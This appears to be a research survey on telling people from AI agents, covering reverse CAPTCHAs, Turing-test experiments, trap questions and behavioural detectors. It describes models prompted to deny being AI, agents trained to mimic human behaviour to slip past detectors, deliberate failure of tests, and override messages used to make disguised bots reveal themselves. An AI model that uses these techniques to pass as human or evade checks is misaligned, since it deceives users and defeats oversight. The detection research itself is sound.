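In early 2026, Moltbook had the opposite problem, with people posing as bots on a social network for AI agents where people may read but not post. Euronews (2026) reported that the site had more than 2.6 million bot members by 12 February, and that an analysis of over 91,000 posts had raised suspicion that people were behind some of them. MIT Technology Review, in an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), found that people posing as bots had written many of the comments that spread most widely. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, cites a researcher at the security firm Wiz who said that nobody could tell the agents' posts from the impostors'.

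To get credentials on Moltbook, an agent had to link itself to a human owner and complete a cryptographic procedure, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. These steps establish who is responsible for an account, but not whether the agent or the owner wrote a given post. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, posted directly by copying the commands that agents use.

The remedy was a reverse CAPTCHA, a task easy for machines that lets AI agents in and keeps people out. Moltbook announced a maths puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text. According to skills.cat's *moltbook bot* instructions for agents, a new post may stay hidden until the agent has solved a maths challenge, though trusted agents can skip it.

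Other programmers had the same idea. *BOTCHA*, which cites Moltbook's lack of enforcement as a reason for creating it, sets 50 maths problems and allows one second to solve them. Its designers expect that a person who copies the problems into a chatbot and the answers back will run out of time. Browser Use, which makes software that connects models to web pages, put a reverse CAPTCHA on its sign-up page. According to daily.dev's *Prove You Are a Robot*, the test hides a maths problem behind odd symbols, erratic capitals and random noise, and an agent that solves it gets access to the service.

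A user quoted one of these puzzles in the Hacker News comments on *Prove you are a robot*. With the noise removed and the Japanese numerals translated, the question is how long a job will take if seven workers would need 17 days but four of them quit after three days. The whole job is 119 days' work for one worker. Seven workers do 21 days' worth in the first three days, which leaves 98 for the remaining three workers, so the job takes 35⅔ days in all. A patient person could solve this with a pencil, even though the noise makes it tedious, and only a time limit would make it impossible.

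The commenter's agent solved it. Another person reported that Claude Code had refused the task as a breach of its usage policy, and a third that Google's Gemma 4 had gone into an endless loop. The two failures are only anecdotes, but in each, an AI model failed a test that is supposed to let AI models in.

### How ACAPTCHA works

Xu and colleagues make a different criticism, that most of the early reverse CAPTCHAs don't test for AI at all. Their examples include decoding text from a standard format, finding prime numbers and computing hashes (short codes calculated from data). A ten-line script can do each of these without AI. One project describes its calculations in ordinary English, which is a step towards testing comprehension, but a simple parser could still pick out the numbers. The same criticism applies to BOTCHA's 50 problems, since a computer doesn't need a language model to add.

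Whether this matters depends on the site. A script that passes shows that nobody did the sums by hand, but a person can write one in an afternoon and use it to post whatever she likes, which is what Moltbook wanted to stop.

ACAPTCHA distinguishes people, scripts and AI agents by three capabilities that a remote server can check: taking actions, such as sending web requests; reasoning about text; and remembering earlier rounds. People have all three but are slow, so Xu and colleagues count a capability only if the respondent can use it within a time limit.

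| Respondent | Acts in time | Reasons in time | Remembers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | no | no | no |
| Ordinary script | yes | no | yes |
| Script that only forwards text to a language model | no | yes | perhaps |
| AI agent | yes | yes | yes |

A session runs as follows.

1. The server picks one of 20 sets of technical narratives, four from each of five fields such as biochemistry and food safety. Each set has three parts with three possible questions per part, which gives 540 different sessions.
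2. It sends the first narrative with a question. The 15-second limit doesn't count the time that messages spend on the network.
3. The second narrative refers back to the first without repeating its conclusion, for instance by mentioning "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". A respondent that has forgotten the first answer can't follow it.
4. The third narrative depends on both of the earlier ones.
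5. A wrong or late answer ends the session. Three right answers in time admit the respondent as an agent.

A language model wrote the narratives, following instructions that make keyword searches useless. Each narrative describes all the candidate answers equally favourably, spreads the important facts across separate paragraphs, and includes an early conclusion that later turns out to be wrong.

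The time limit has to be much longer than agents need and much shorter than people need. Xu and colleagues used measurements from Claude Code for the agents' times. They estimated people's times by simulating 500 attempts, using published figures for reading, deciding and typing plus an allowance for rereading. The median was about 250 seconds a round, and the quickest attempts took somewhat under 100.

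The simulation couldn't have produced a person who passes, so its result isn't independent evidence that people fail. Every simulated reader read the whole text at no more than five tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). The shortest narrative has 352 tokens, so even the fastest reader needed 70 seconds for it. In 15 seconds, someone reading at that top speed would cover 75 tokens, or about a ninth of an average narrative, and would have no time left to type. Because the facts are deliberately scattered, that will rarely be enough, and few unaided people are likely to get through three rounds. Still, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with human subjects would provide stronger support for the test.

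The 15-second limit looks stricter than necessary. By the paper's own estimate, any limit from 16 to 89 seconds would let more than 95 per cent of agent sessions finish in time, but fewer than 5 per cent of human attempts. A site could allow 45 seconds, which would reject fewer agents that run on slow servers and still be far too short for nearly all people.

Xu and colleagues expect the test to become more effective over time. Ordinary CAPTCHAs grew weaker as AI caught up with people, but they expect models to get faster at this test while human reading speed stays the same. The argument is good for unaided people, but failing the test still wouldn't show that the test-taker is human, because a faster machine can fail deliberately.

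### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

Passing a sound task that is easy for machines is close to proof that a machine did the work. How much more it proves depends on the task, since doing fifty sums in a second requires only a script. *agentproof*, another library for reverse CAPTCHAs, sensibly describes its challenge as a test of whether the visitor can recover and carry out a garbled instruction as a language model would, not as proof of what the visitor is.

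ACAPTCHA also requires reading and memory, but a program that passes may still be unable to book a flight or do anything else that people expect of agents. Xu and colleagues don't count a script that only forwards text to a language model as an agent, on the grounds that it can't act. By their definition, though, the script becomes an agent if a few added lines send the model's answers back to the server. They accept this, and say that the test verifies an agent only within the setting it uses.

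Passing the test also doesn't establish who is in charge. Xu and colleagues concede that their design can't exclude a person whose tools meet all the requirements in time. Even the genuine agents on Moltbook acted for somebody. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, told MIT Technology Review that "humans are involved at every step of the process", from setting up an agent to publishing its posts. A reverse CAPTCHA can confirm that a machine was present when the challenge arrived, but the agent's next post may still express its owner's opinions.

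A failure has more possible explanations. Even on a site for agents, where machines have no reason to fail on purpose, it may come from a person, a script, a slow or confused agent, or a model that refuses the task, as Claude Code reportedly did. Claude Code also failed ACAPTCHA often while trying to pass, so a site that bars every visitor after one failure will bar many of the agents it is meant to admit. It could allow a second attempt with a new set of narratives, which would let in few additional people if unaided people almost never pass.

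In a chat, where a machine has a reason to fail, a test works better if the respondent doesn't recognise it. Two of the five effective tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues were hidden instructions to give an unlikely answer, much like the white text in the 2025 survey. An agent that obeyed one revealed that it was a machine without having to decide whether to show its ability, but the agent whose designer knew about the instructions did not reveal itself.

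## Can questions in a conversation reveal an AI?

Questions can expose an AI that nobody has prepared for them. But in the best recent experiments, people who could ask anything did no better than chance at identifying models that had a well-written prompt.

### The three-party test

The fullest evidence comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two hidden witnesses at once for up to five minutes. The interrogator knew that one witness was a person and the other a machine, and then had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, without learning whether their verdicts were right. The analysis covers 1,023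 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it background information, such as recent news and, for the student games, the current psychology courses. In some games they used a longer "persona" prompt, which also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer games.

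| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | – |

Across both groups in the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time with the persona and 36 per cent without it. LLaMa won 56 per cent with it and 38 per cent without. GPT-4o, a modern model that played without a persona, won 21 per cent, about the same as the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

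If interrogators couldn't tell the witnesses apart, they would judge the machine to be the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 per cent of the time. The two witnesses did differ, but GPT-4.5 fitted people's idea of a person better than the real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Expectations about machines also affected the verdicts. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, much as a judge in 1991 had taken a Shakespeare expert for a computer.

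### More time and other judges

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's five minutes were part of his prediction, not a rule of the game. To see whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen ran 396 further games of 15 minutes each, with 205 people from Prolific and nearly three times as many messages per conversation as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators still did no better than chance against either model, although they easily identified ELIZA.

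The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. LLaMa is the only language model in both experiments, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent. Chance could explain the drop, and interrogators were still wrong more often than right.

A Finnish experiment gave judges even longer, with games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to struggle because it was trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Thirty-six judges each sent questions to a hidden person and to ChatGPT 5.2. Their final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of the decided verdicts could be between about 35 and 68 per cent, so the judges may still have had a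 modest ability to spot the model. The model was also told to match the length of the person's answer, which gave it an advantage.

ChatGPT 5.2 came up with the Finnish persona itself. The researchers described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt, and it proposed short replies, small hesitations, some forgetfulness and no lists. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen doubts that the models have "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have done this well enough in the Finnish experiment, which weakens that reassuring reading of the American results.

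Whether experts would do better is still uncertain. In the public online game described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), players were more accurate if they knew more about language models or had played more games. In the three-party test, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference, but those participants rated their own knowledge. Jones and Bergen list as future work trials with specialists in AI or psychology, with rewards for accuracy, and with feedback after each game.

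The 2023 game is closer to an ordinary chat, because each player questioned a single witness. Players judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7 per cent of games, and real people in 66 per cent. Real people were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely as GPT-4 to be judged human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a much larger game, in which more than 1.5 million users had two-minute chats and recognised bots 60 per cent of the time.

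Software identified the AI in the same conversations more often than people did. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The human interrogators had judged 54.6 per cent of these pairs correctly, compared with 77.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.4 per cent for GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text. When the AI witness had a persona, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8 to 59.0 per cent and the interrogators' fell from 68.5 to 39.9 per cent, while GPTZero's barely changed.

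Someone in a chat could paste the conversation into an AI detector such as GPTZero, but GPTZero classified only 77.4 per cent of single conversations correctly. It identified ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, whereas Claude did so every time. The AI witnesses were older than the judges, which may have seen text from those models in training. No judge's accuracy rose steadily with the length of the conversation.

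### What people ask

Interrogators in the three-party test used small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing's sample questions were about arithmetic, chess and poetry.

The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. Few people did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tricks worked or whether skilful interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

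People most often cited style of language as the reason for their verdicts (27 per cent of reasons), but they were more accurate when they noticed how a witness handled questions, or when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. A model can feign ignorance, as the survey program did when it missed state capitals, but it has to do so at the right moments to pass as human.

In a Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 judgments by the kind of clue behind them and scored each kind from 1 (always right) through 0 (no better than chance) to −1 (always wrong). Judgments based on language did worse than chance, scoring −0.35. In 23 of them, the judge took colloquial spoken Finnish as a sign of a human; two of these were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Clues about the respondent's self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14. Clues about the known limits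 of language models scored 0.29, but there were only 24 such judgments, so the higher score may be due to chance.

### Counting letters and other weak spots

A better-known approach is to ask a trap question, which exploits a known weakness of language models. In 2023 a single trap question could work very well. *Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of them called FLAIR. The questions that are easy for humans involve counting how often a letter occurs in a string of 30 characters, applying a rule for swapping letters (under which, for example, "peach" becomes "mango"), making random changes to a string of ones and zeros, counting islands on a small grid, and recognising pictures made of keyboard characters.

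Ten people answered ten questions of each type. They had 10 seconds for most questions and 30 seconds for the random changes and the pictures. GPT-4 answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, and by writing a program.

| Question | People | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Swap letters by a rule | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
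| Make random changes | 100% | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| Count islands | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Pick out character pictures | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Turn character pictures upright | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Match a cropped piece | 94% | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| Recall long lists or obscure facts | 6% | 99% | 99% | – |
| Multiply four-digit numbers | 2% | 99% | 99% | – |

Letter counting was hard because a language model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. The questions also required an answer "without explanation", which stopped the model from working through the string. When GPT-4 answered directly, people were almost five times as likely as the model to count correctly. When it wrote a short program instead, a correct count no longer helped distinguish a person from the model.

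In 2023 the researchers had to tell GPT-4 to write the program. AI agents now routinely write and run code, so the first four types of question should no longer stop them. The pictures made of characters stayed difficult for longer, and GPT-4o could handle only the simplest. But a program can turn the characters back into an ordinary image, and models have become good at recognising images.

The last two rows are tasks that are easy for machines, which a model can fail on purpose. The multiplication result has another weakness, because Wang and colleagues accepted any answer within 10 per cent of the true product. For 4,812 × 6,307, the estimate 5,000 × 6,000 is close enough, and many people could work that out in ten seconds if they knew an estimate would count.

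A year later, *Are You Human?* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, 2024) tested nine leading models with simple counting and number questions while they played a car salesman or a fake tax inspector. One question was to multiply the smallest positive whole number below 100 by the largest negative one above −100. The answer is −1, and people found this type hard too. The models failed 78.4 per cent of the time, often because they ignored the question and continued the sales talk or the threats.

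People got 78 per cent right, so on these averages a machine was about 3.5 times as likely as a person to answer wrongly. The best model averaged 56 per cent, which made it only twice as likely as a person to answer wrongly. Part of the gap came from the role-play, which the people didn't have to do. The models scored better when told only to solve such problems. Gressel and colleagues expected models with access to tools to make these questions obsolete soon.

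### Orders, nonsense and forbidden requests

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the other person's messages as text, and it is trained to follow instructions. A message with new instructions can therefore override the operator's, and a model posing as a car salesman may say that it is a chatbot. Gressel and colleagues tried 165 such messages, some of them in code or in languages with little text online, and the models dropped their roles 22.9 per cent of the time.

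They also sent such messages to 41 people and found, from fluent answers in Hmong and Zulu, that 20 were using language models to reply. An automated judge mistook 11 per cent of the other people's replies for a machine's. Most of these were careless replies like "sure". Machines were therefore about twice as likely as people to give a reply that the judge labelled as a machine's, while people were less than 1.2 times as likely as machines to give one it labelled as human.

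An operator can weaken these tricks by warning the model about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing the salesman, gave itself away in 86 per cent of all challenges with a plain prompt, and in 44 per cent when the prompt described the tricks and how to handle them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent. Developers can also train a model to put its operator's instructions first.

Nonsense may work for a related reason. Chatbots are usually designed to be helpful, so one may interpret a random string of letters where a person would type "what?". A question with a false premise can work the same way. For example, a model might give a date when asked what year the Eiffel Tower moved to Lyon. This fails if the model notices the false premise or has instructions to be vague and a little slow, as ChatGPT 5.2 had in Finland. Some people also play along with silly questions, so a silly answer is only weak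 evidence of an AI.

Other judges ask for something that commercial models refuse, such as an insult or instructions for a crime, and treat a polite refusal as a sign of an AI. This works only if the model still follows its developer's rules while playing a role. Every model that Gressel and colleagues tried agreed to play the rude tax inspector, even though the role's purpose was fraud. An operator can also download a model and retrain it to refuse less. Refusal is a poor sign of a machine anyway, because many people would turn down the same request from a stranger.

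### Bodies and places

Questions about the smell of a room or the view from a window used to expose programs that had nothing to say on such subjects. Language models can't smell a room or look out of a window either, but Jones and Bergen think they easily imitate answers to such questions because people have written at length about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. In the Finnish games, judgments based on physical surroundings or the senses scored zero, though there were only 14 of them.

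Specialised experience may be harder to fake. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and the facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The judges had the same experience themselves, so they could recognise an answer that lacked it. That advantage may not last, because climbers also write about fear and models can learn from what they write.

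Questions about local knowledge have similar limits. The San Diego students could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat, and they were more accurate than the Prolific participants. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time. A local question helps only if the judge knows the answer and the machine can't get it from its prompt or a web search.

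### Questions that need a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) argued that a careful interrogator would always expose a machine that hadn't experienced the world as people do. The interrogator would probe associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after reading "bread" than after "dog". An interrogator could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before, give both witnesses the same task, and name the one closer to the group's average as the human.

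French's argument doesn't depend on reaction times, and he also proposed rating games. The interrogator might ask how good "Flugly" would be, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Other questions might be how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or pens as weapons. French thought most people would prefer Flugly for the bear because it faintly suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". A machine can't look up an invented word, and nobody could program in every association in advance. The interrogator would again compare the witnesses' answers with those of a group of people, this time on 50 to 100 questions.

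French meant this as a criticism of Turing's test. He compared it to a test for flight used by islanders who know only seagulls, in which something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. A helicopter would fail. In 2000 he restated the point in *Peeking behind the screen*, calling Turing's test too hard and too centred on humans to measure intelligence in general. The focus on humans is not a defect when someone only wants to know whether she is talking to a person.

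Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a machine could get the associations from text. He used the AltaVista search engine to count how often words appeared close together on about 350 million web pages. "Flugly" was no use as a search term, so he searched for any word beginning with "Flu".

| Flugly as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Rating, 1 to 10 |
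|---|---|---|
| A teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| A glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |

The order matches French's. The evidence is thin, since the actress's rating is based on a single page and Turney decided how to turn each question into a search. But he fixed the method beforehand and allowed himself only one try per question.

In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French replied that the co-occurrence method failed even on simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words. He added that a clever interrogator would still expose a machine that could answer many of them.

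Language models have since made the first objection much weaker. They also learn from text, but they take account of context, which Turney's counts didn't. French's assumption that a machine could hardly acquire human associations without living a human life now looks doubtful, because people who have lived such lives wrote the text these models learn from. The three-party tests don't refute his stronger claim, however, since their interrogators didn't have polls of other people's ratings.

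French's procedure could mistake a model for the human, because it picks whichever one's ratings are closer to the group's average. One person's ratings will differ from that average because people have their own tastes and histories. A model trained on the writing of millions might come closer to it than most individuals do.

### Who gets past a trap

Traps expose some AI systems much more often than others. One combination of override tricks exposed Mistral's model 93 per cent of the time, far above the average for such tricks.

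A question that exposes only crude chatbots doesn't help someone who has already ruled them out. Suppose that nine in ten machines on a dating site are crude chatbots, which always fail the question, and the rest are well-prompted models, which always pass it, as people do. A person is then ten times as likely to pass as a randomly chosen machine. But if a user has already chatted sensibly with a match for an hour, the match can't be a crude chatbot, and a well-prompted model is as likely to pass as a person.

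Operators can also practise on a trap they know about, as the designer of the undetected survey agent did. Wang and colleagues and Gressel and colleagues both posted their questions online, where operators can find them. But Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed list of clues that fooled their automated judges, partly so that developers wouldn't tune models to the benchmark.

### Asking outright

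In 19 per cent of the five-minute games, interrogators asked the witness directly whether it was human. Asking works if the AI's operator hasn't told it to lie. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would easily fail the test, for instance by admitting that it is an AI.

A company that wants its chatbot to be honest about being an AI has to make sure the chatbot recognises when users are asking. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) collects many ways users ask, and a simple text classifier failed to recognise "please tell me you are a human" as one of them.

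Admitting to being an AI is strong evidence of being one, since few people claim to be a machine except as a joke. How strongly a denial points to a person depends on who operates the bot. If 95 per cent of customer-service bots would admit to being AI, a person is about 20 times as likely as one of those bots to deny it. A romance scammer will tell the bot to deny it, and then the denial is not evidence of a person. The instruction takes one line, and the prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for itself in the Finnish experiment included it.

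## Does the way a task is done reveal more than the answer?

The way a task is done often reveals more than the answer, at least when nobody has trained the agent to act like a person. Two visitors may select the same four pictures from a grid, one working along the rows and the other starting with the obvious pictures. A website that records their clicks will have the same answer from both but different process traces. HLL's trace rule cut Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 64 points, though nobody tried that rule on people. Other researchers have compared the traces of people and agents directly.

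### Thirty short tasks

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for looking at process. It introduces CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 tasks made up of CAPTCHA puzzles and 29 tasks from cognitive psychology. Psychologists have long used such tasks to infer how people think from the pattern of their choices and mistakes. In a digit-span task, for example, someone repeats a list of digits, and the researcher notes whether the mistakes fall at the beginning, middle or end.

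The study went as follows.

1. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept 97, after dropping runs with technical problems. No task had more than ten trials or took more than a minute.
2. They ran three agents through the same tasks 50 times each, which made 150 runs. The agents were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On each trial an agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as a point to click, and separate software carried it out.
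3. They reduced each run of a task to one score, such as accuracy or points earned, and several measurements of how the respondent had done it.
4. They compared the scores. On 13 of the 30 tasks, people's and agents' scores did not differ significantly.
5. For each task they trained one classifier on the process measurements and another on the score alone, and tested both on runs that they had kept out of the training.

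The CAPTCHA puzzles show the idea most simply. People and agents scored about the same, but they differed in the order of their clicks, in how often they changed direction across the grid, and in how many squares they selected beyond the right ones. (The equal scores are a little surprising. The same three models had solved at most 2 per cent of the sixteen-square puzzles on Google's demonstration page, so the laboratory versions were probably easier or the marking more lenient.)

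The Iowa Gambling Task, a card game, shows what a richer trace contains. The player draws ten cards and chooses one of four decks, A to D, for each draw. Decks C and D are less risky. Here are two invented players.

| Decks chosen, in order | Draws from C or D | Draws from C or D, first half → second half | Repeats of the previous deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B D A C C D C C D | 7 of 10 | 2 → 5 | 2 of 9 |
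| C C C C A C C B C A | 7 of 10 | 4 → 3 | 4 of 9 |

Two players can finish with the same balance even if one tried every deck before settling on the safer ones and the other began with a safe deck and strayed from it later. That difference is visible in the order of their choices but not in their final scores. Rmus and colleagues also measured how often a player stayed with a deck after winning and left it after losing.

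Cohen's d measures how far an agent was from people. It is the difference between their averages on a measurement, divided by the typical spread within the groups. On the card game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.32 away from people on average, GPT-5 1.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56. On another task, in which players pay to uncover numbers before guessing which row has the higher average, GPT-5 was only 0.27 away. So agents don't have one machine-like style across tasks, and an agent that goes undetected on one task may be detected on another.

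### What an AUC of 0.88 means

Rmus and colleagues report their classifiers' success as AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of agents that a classifier catches against the share of people it wrongly flags, as one moves the threshold for flagging. The area under it has a plain meaning. Pick one agent's run and one person's run at random, and let S be how machine-like the classifier rates each of them. Then

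AUC = P(S_agent > S_person) + ½ P(S_agent = S_person)

A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always rates the agent's run as more machine-like than the human's has an AUC of 1. On the 13 tasks with matching scores, the process classifiers averaged 0.88 and the score classifiers 0.55.

The second number is low partly because the researchers picked those 13 tasks for having scores that didn't separate people from agents, so a classifier that had only the scores was bound to do little better than guessing. On the other 17 tasks, the averages were 0.87 for process and 0.80 for scores, a much smaller advantage. More importantly, the process classifiers did just as well when the scores matched as when they didn't.

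A site still has to choose a threshold, and the AUC alone doesn't give the error rates at that threshold. The table gives the results for a classifier with an AUC of 0.88, assuming its ratings of people and of agents both follow bell curves with the same spread. That assumption is a simplification, and 0.88 is an average over 13 classifiers.

| People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | A flag favours a machine by | No flag favours a person by |
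|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 25 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5% | 51% | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20% | 79% | 4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

If a site rarely flags humans, a flag is strong evidence that a visitor is an AI agent, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the visitor is human. For the absence of a flag to be even four times as likely for a human as for an agent, the site would have to flag a fifth of its human visitors.

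Using several tasks should help, since Rmus and colleagues found that measurements from different tasks were only weakly correlated. But the gain may be small. Their classifier that combined measurements from three tasks had an AUC of 0.89, hardly above the average for a single task, although it had the harder task of separating people from eight models instead of three.

Two further points limit what the 0.88 shows. First, many of the process measurements are patterns of right and wrong answers, such as accuracy on the first, middle and last digits of a list. These patterns give a site more information than the total score, but they don't record behaviour the way a mouse track does. Second, the classifiers for single tasks were trained and tested on the same three agents, so their AUC doesn't measure how well they would detect an unfamiliar one.

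### Training models to act like people

Rmus and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method on three tasks that could be written as text: the card game, the number-uncovering task, and a sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. They began with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Then they trained five open models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. The first taught a model to predict each choice a person made. The second added a penalty whenever the model's overall process measurements, such as how often it repeated a deck, strayed from the human average.

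The researchers tested each trained model on the measurements it had trained on, on other measurements from the same task, and on a different task. They also counted how many runs the combined classifier rated as more likely human than not. Figures for the trained models are averages over the five sizes.

| Model and test | Distance from people | Runs classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
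| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained on choices, same task | 0.40 | 42% |
| Trained on process, same measurements | 0.22 | 66% |
| Trained on process, other measurements | 0.36 | 39% |
| Trained on process, different task | 0.66 | 20% |
| Trained on choices, different task | 0.62 | 17% |

For the tests on other measurements or a different task, the percentages come from classifiers built for those measurements or that task.

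One can read these results as good news for detection. Three of the researchers argue in Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that the method is robust as long as the model doesn't know how it will be judged. Learning to match people on one task did little to help the models match them on the next. Larger models didn't do better either. On a different task, the smallest process-trained model passed as human in 31 per cent of runs and the largest in 18 per cent. A site might therefore keep detecting agents by continually changing its tasks, and Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new ones automatically.

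The same results also show that a known test can fail quickly. Each round of training used recordings from only about half of the 97 people. Suppose the classifier rates 85 per cent of real people as human. A person would then be about 11 times as likely as GPT-5 to be rated human, but only 1.3 times as likely as the average process-trained model. The largest of those models was rated human in 90.5 per cent of its runs, making it slightly more likely than a person to be rated human.

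A commercial detector is likely to fall between these extremes, because anyone can see the task on the page but only the company knows what it measures. The closest test in the experiment used other measurements from the same task, and 39 per cent of runs passed as human. On the same assumption about people, a person would be about twice as likely as an agent to be rated human. That seems the fairest single number to take from the experiment, although a company could improve on it. Rmus and colleagues left the trained models out of the classifier's training data, whereas a company that had caught some of them would include them.

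Three tasks are not enough to support the broader claims in Roundtable's article that simulating human psychology is "exponentially more challenging" than getting past one-time checks, and that models aren't becoming more human as they become more capable. The second claim rests partly on a small Qwen model being closer to people, at a distance of 0.86, than the three big agents were. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than Qwen on the card game, and Qwen worked from text while the agents worked from screenshots.

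Three of the CogCAPTCHA30 paper's four authors work for the company behind Roundtable and Proof of Human, which sells detection based on behaviour. The fourth, Thomas Griffiths, is at Princeton. The agents tested date from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The agents worked from still screenshots, which put them at a disadvantage in tasks with moving pictures. Rmus and colleagues expect that disadvantage to shrink. Newer agents score better, but it is unknown whether they also do the tasks in a more human way.

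### Typing, scrolling and reading

Researchers without a product to sell have found even larger differences in more ordinary behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write in a forum on a website built for the study. They then trained software to identify whether a person or one of the seven agents had produced each session. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the software finds most of each group's sessions and is usually right when it assigns a session to a group. The software scored 0.82 using browser data, such as screen size and fonts, and 0.999 using behaviour.

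Three of the agents pasted text into a field, and Manus typed with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last. People scrolled smoothly, while the agents moved down the page in jumps. Use of the delete key did not work as a sign, since two agents pressed it about as often as people did, one of them because it tended to type an entry, erase it and type it again.

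The researchers tried Cloudflare's bot detection on the same seven agents, and it stopped only one. The comparison somewhat favors the new software, which was trained on those agents, while Cloudflare's has to work across the whole web. Each student also did every task three times, so unless the researchers kept each student's sessions together when they divided the data, the software was tested on students whose other sessions were in its training data.

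Many of these signs come from the program that operates the browser, so they are weak evidence of how the model thinks. The source code of one agent, Skyvern, sets the pause between keys at 10 milliseconds. Claude normally filled in a whole field at once, but it typed key by key in the forum task because the instructions asked for that. Even then, it typed far faster than any person. A developer can change this behavior in an update for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection. The card-game measurements are less affected because they depend on the model's choices.

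*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) likewise reports that behaviour can separate agents whose network data look alike. Most of the agents it studied relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, but Skyvern's mouse movements looked human. Skyvern's typing and scrolling had helped identify it in the FP-Agent study, so a detector that checked only mouse movements could miss an agent that a broader detector would catch.

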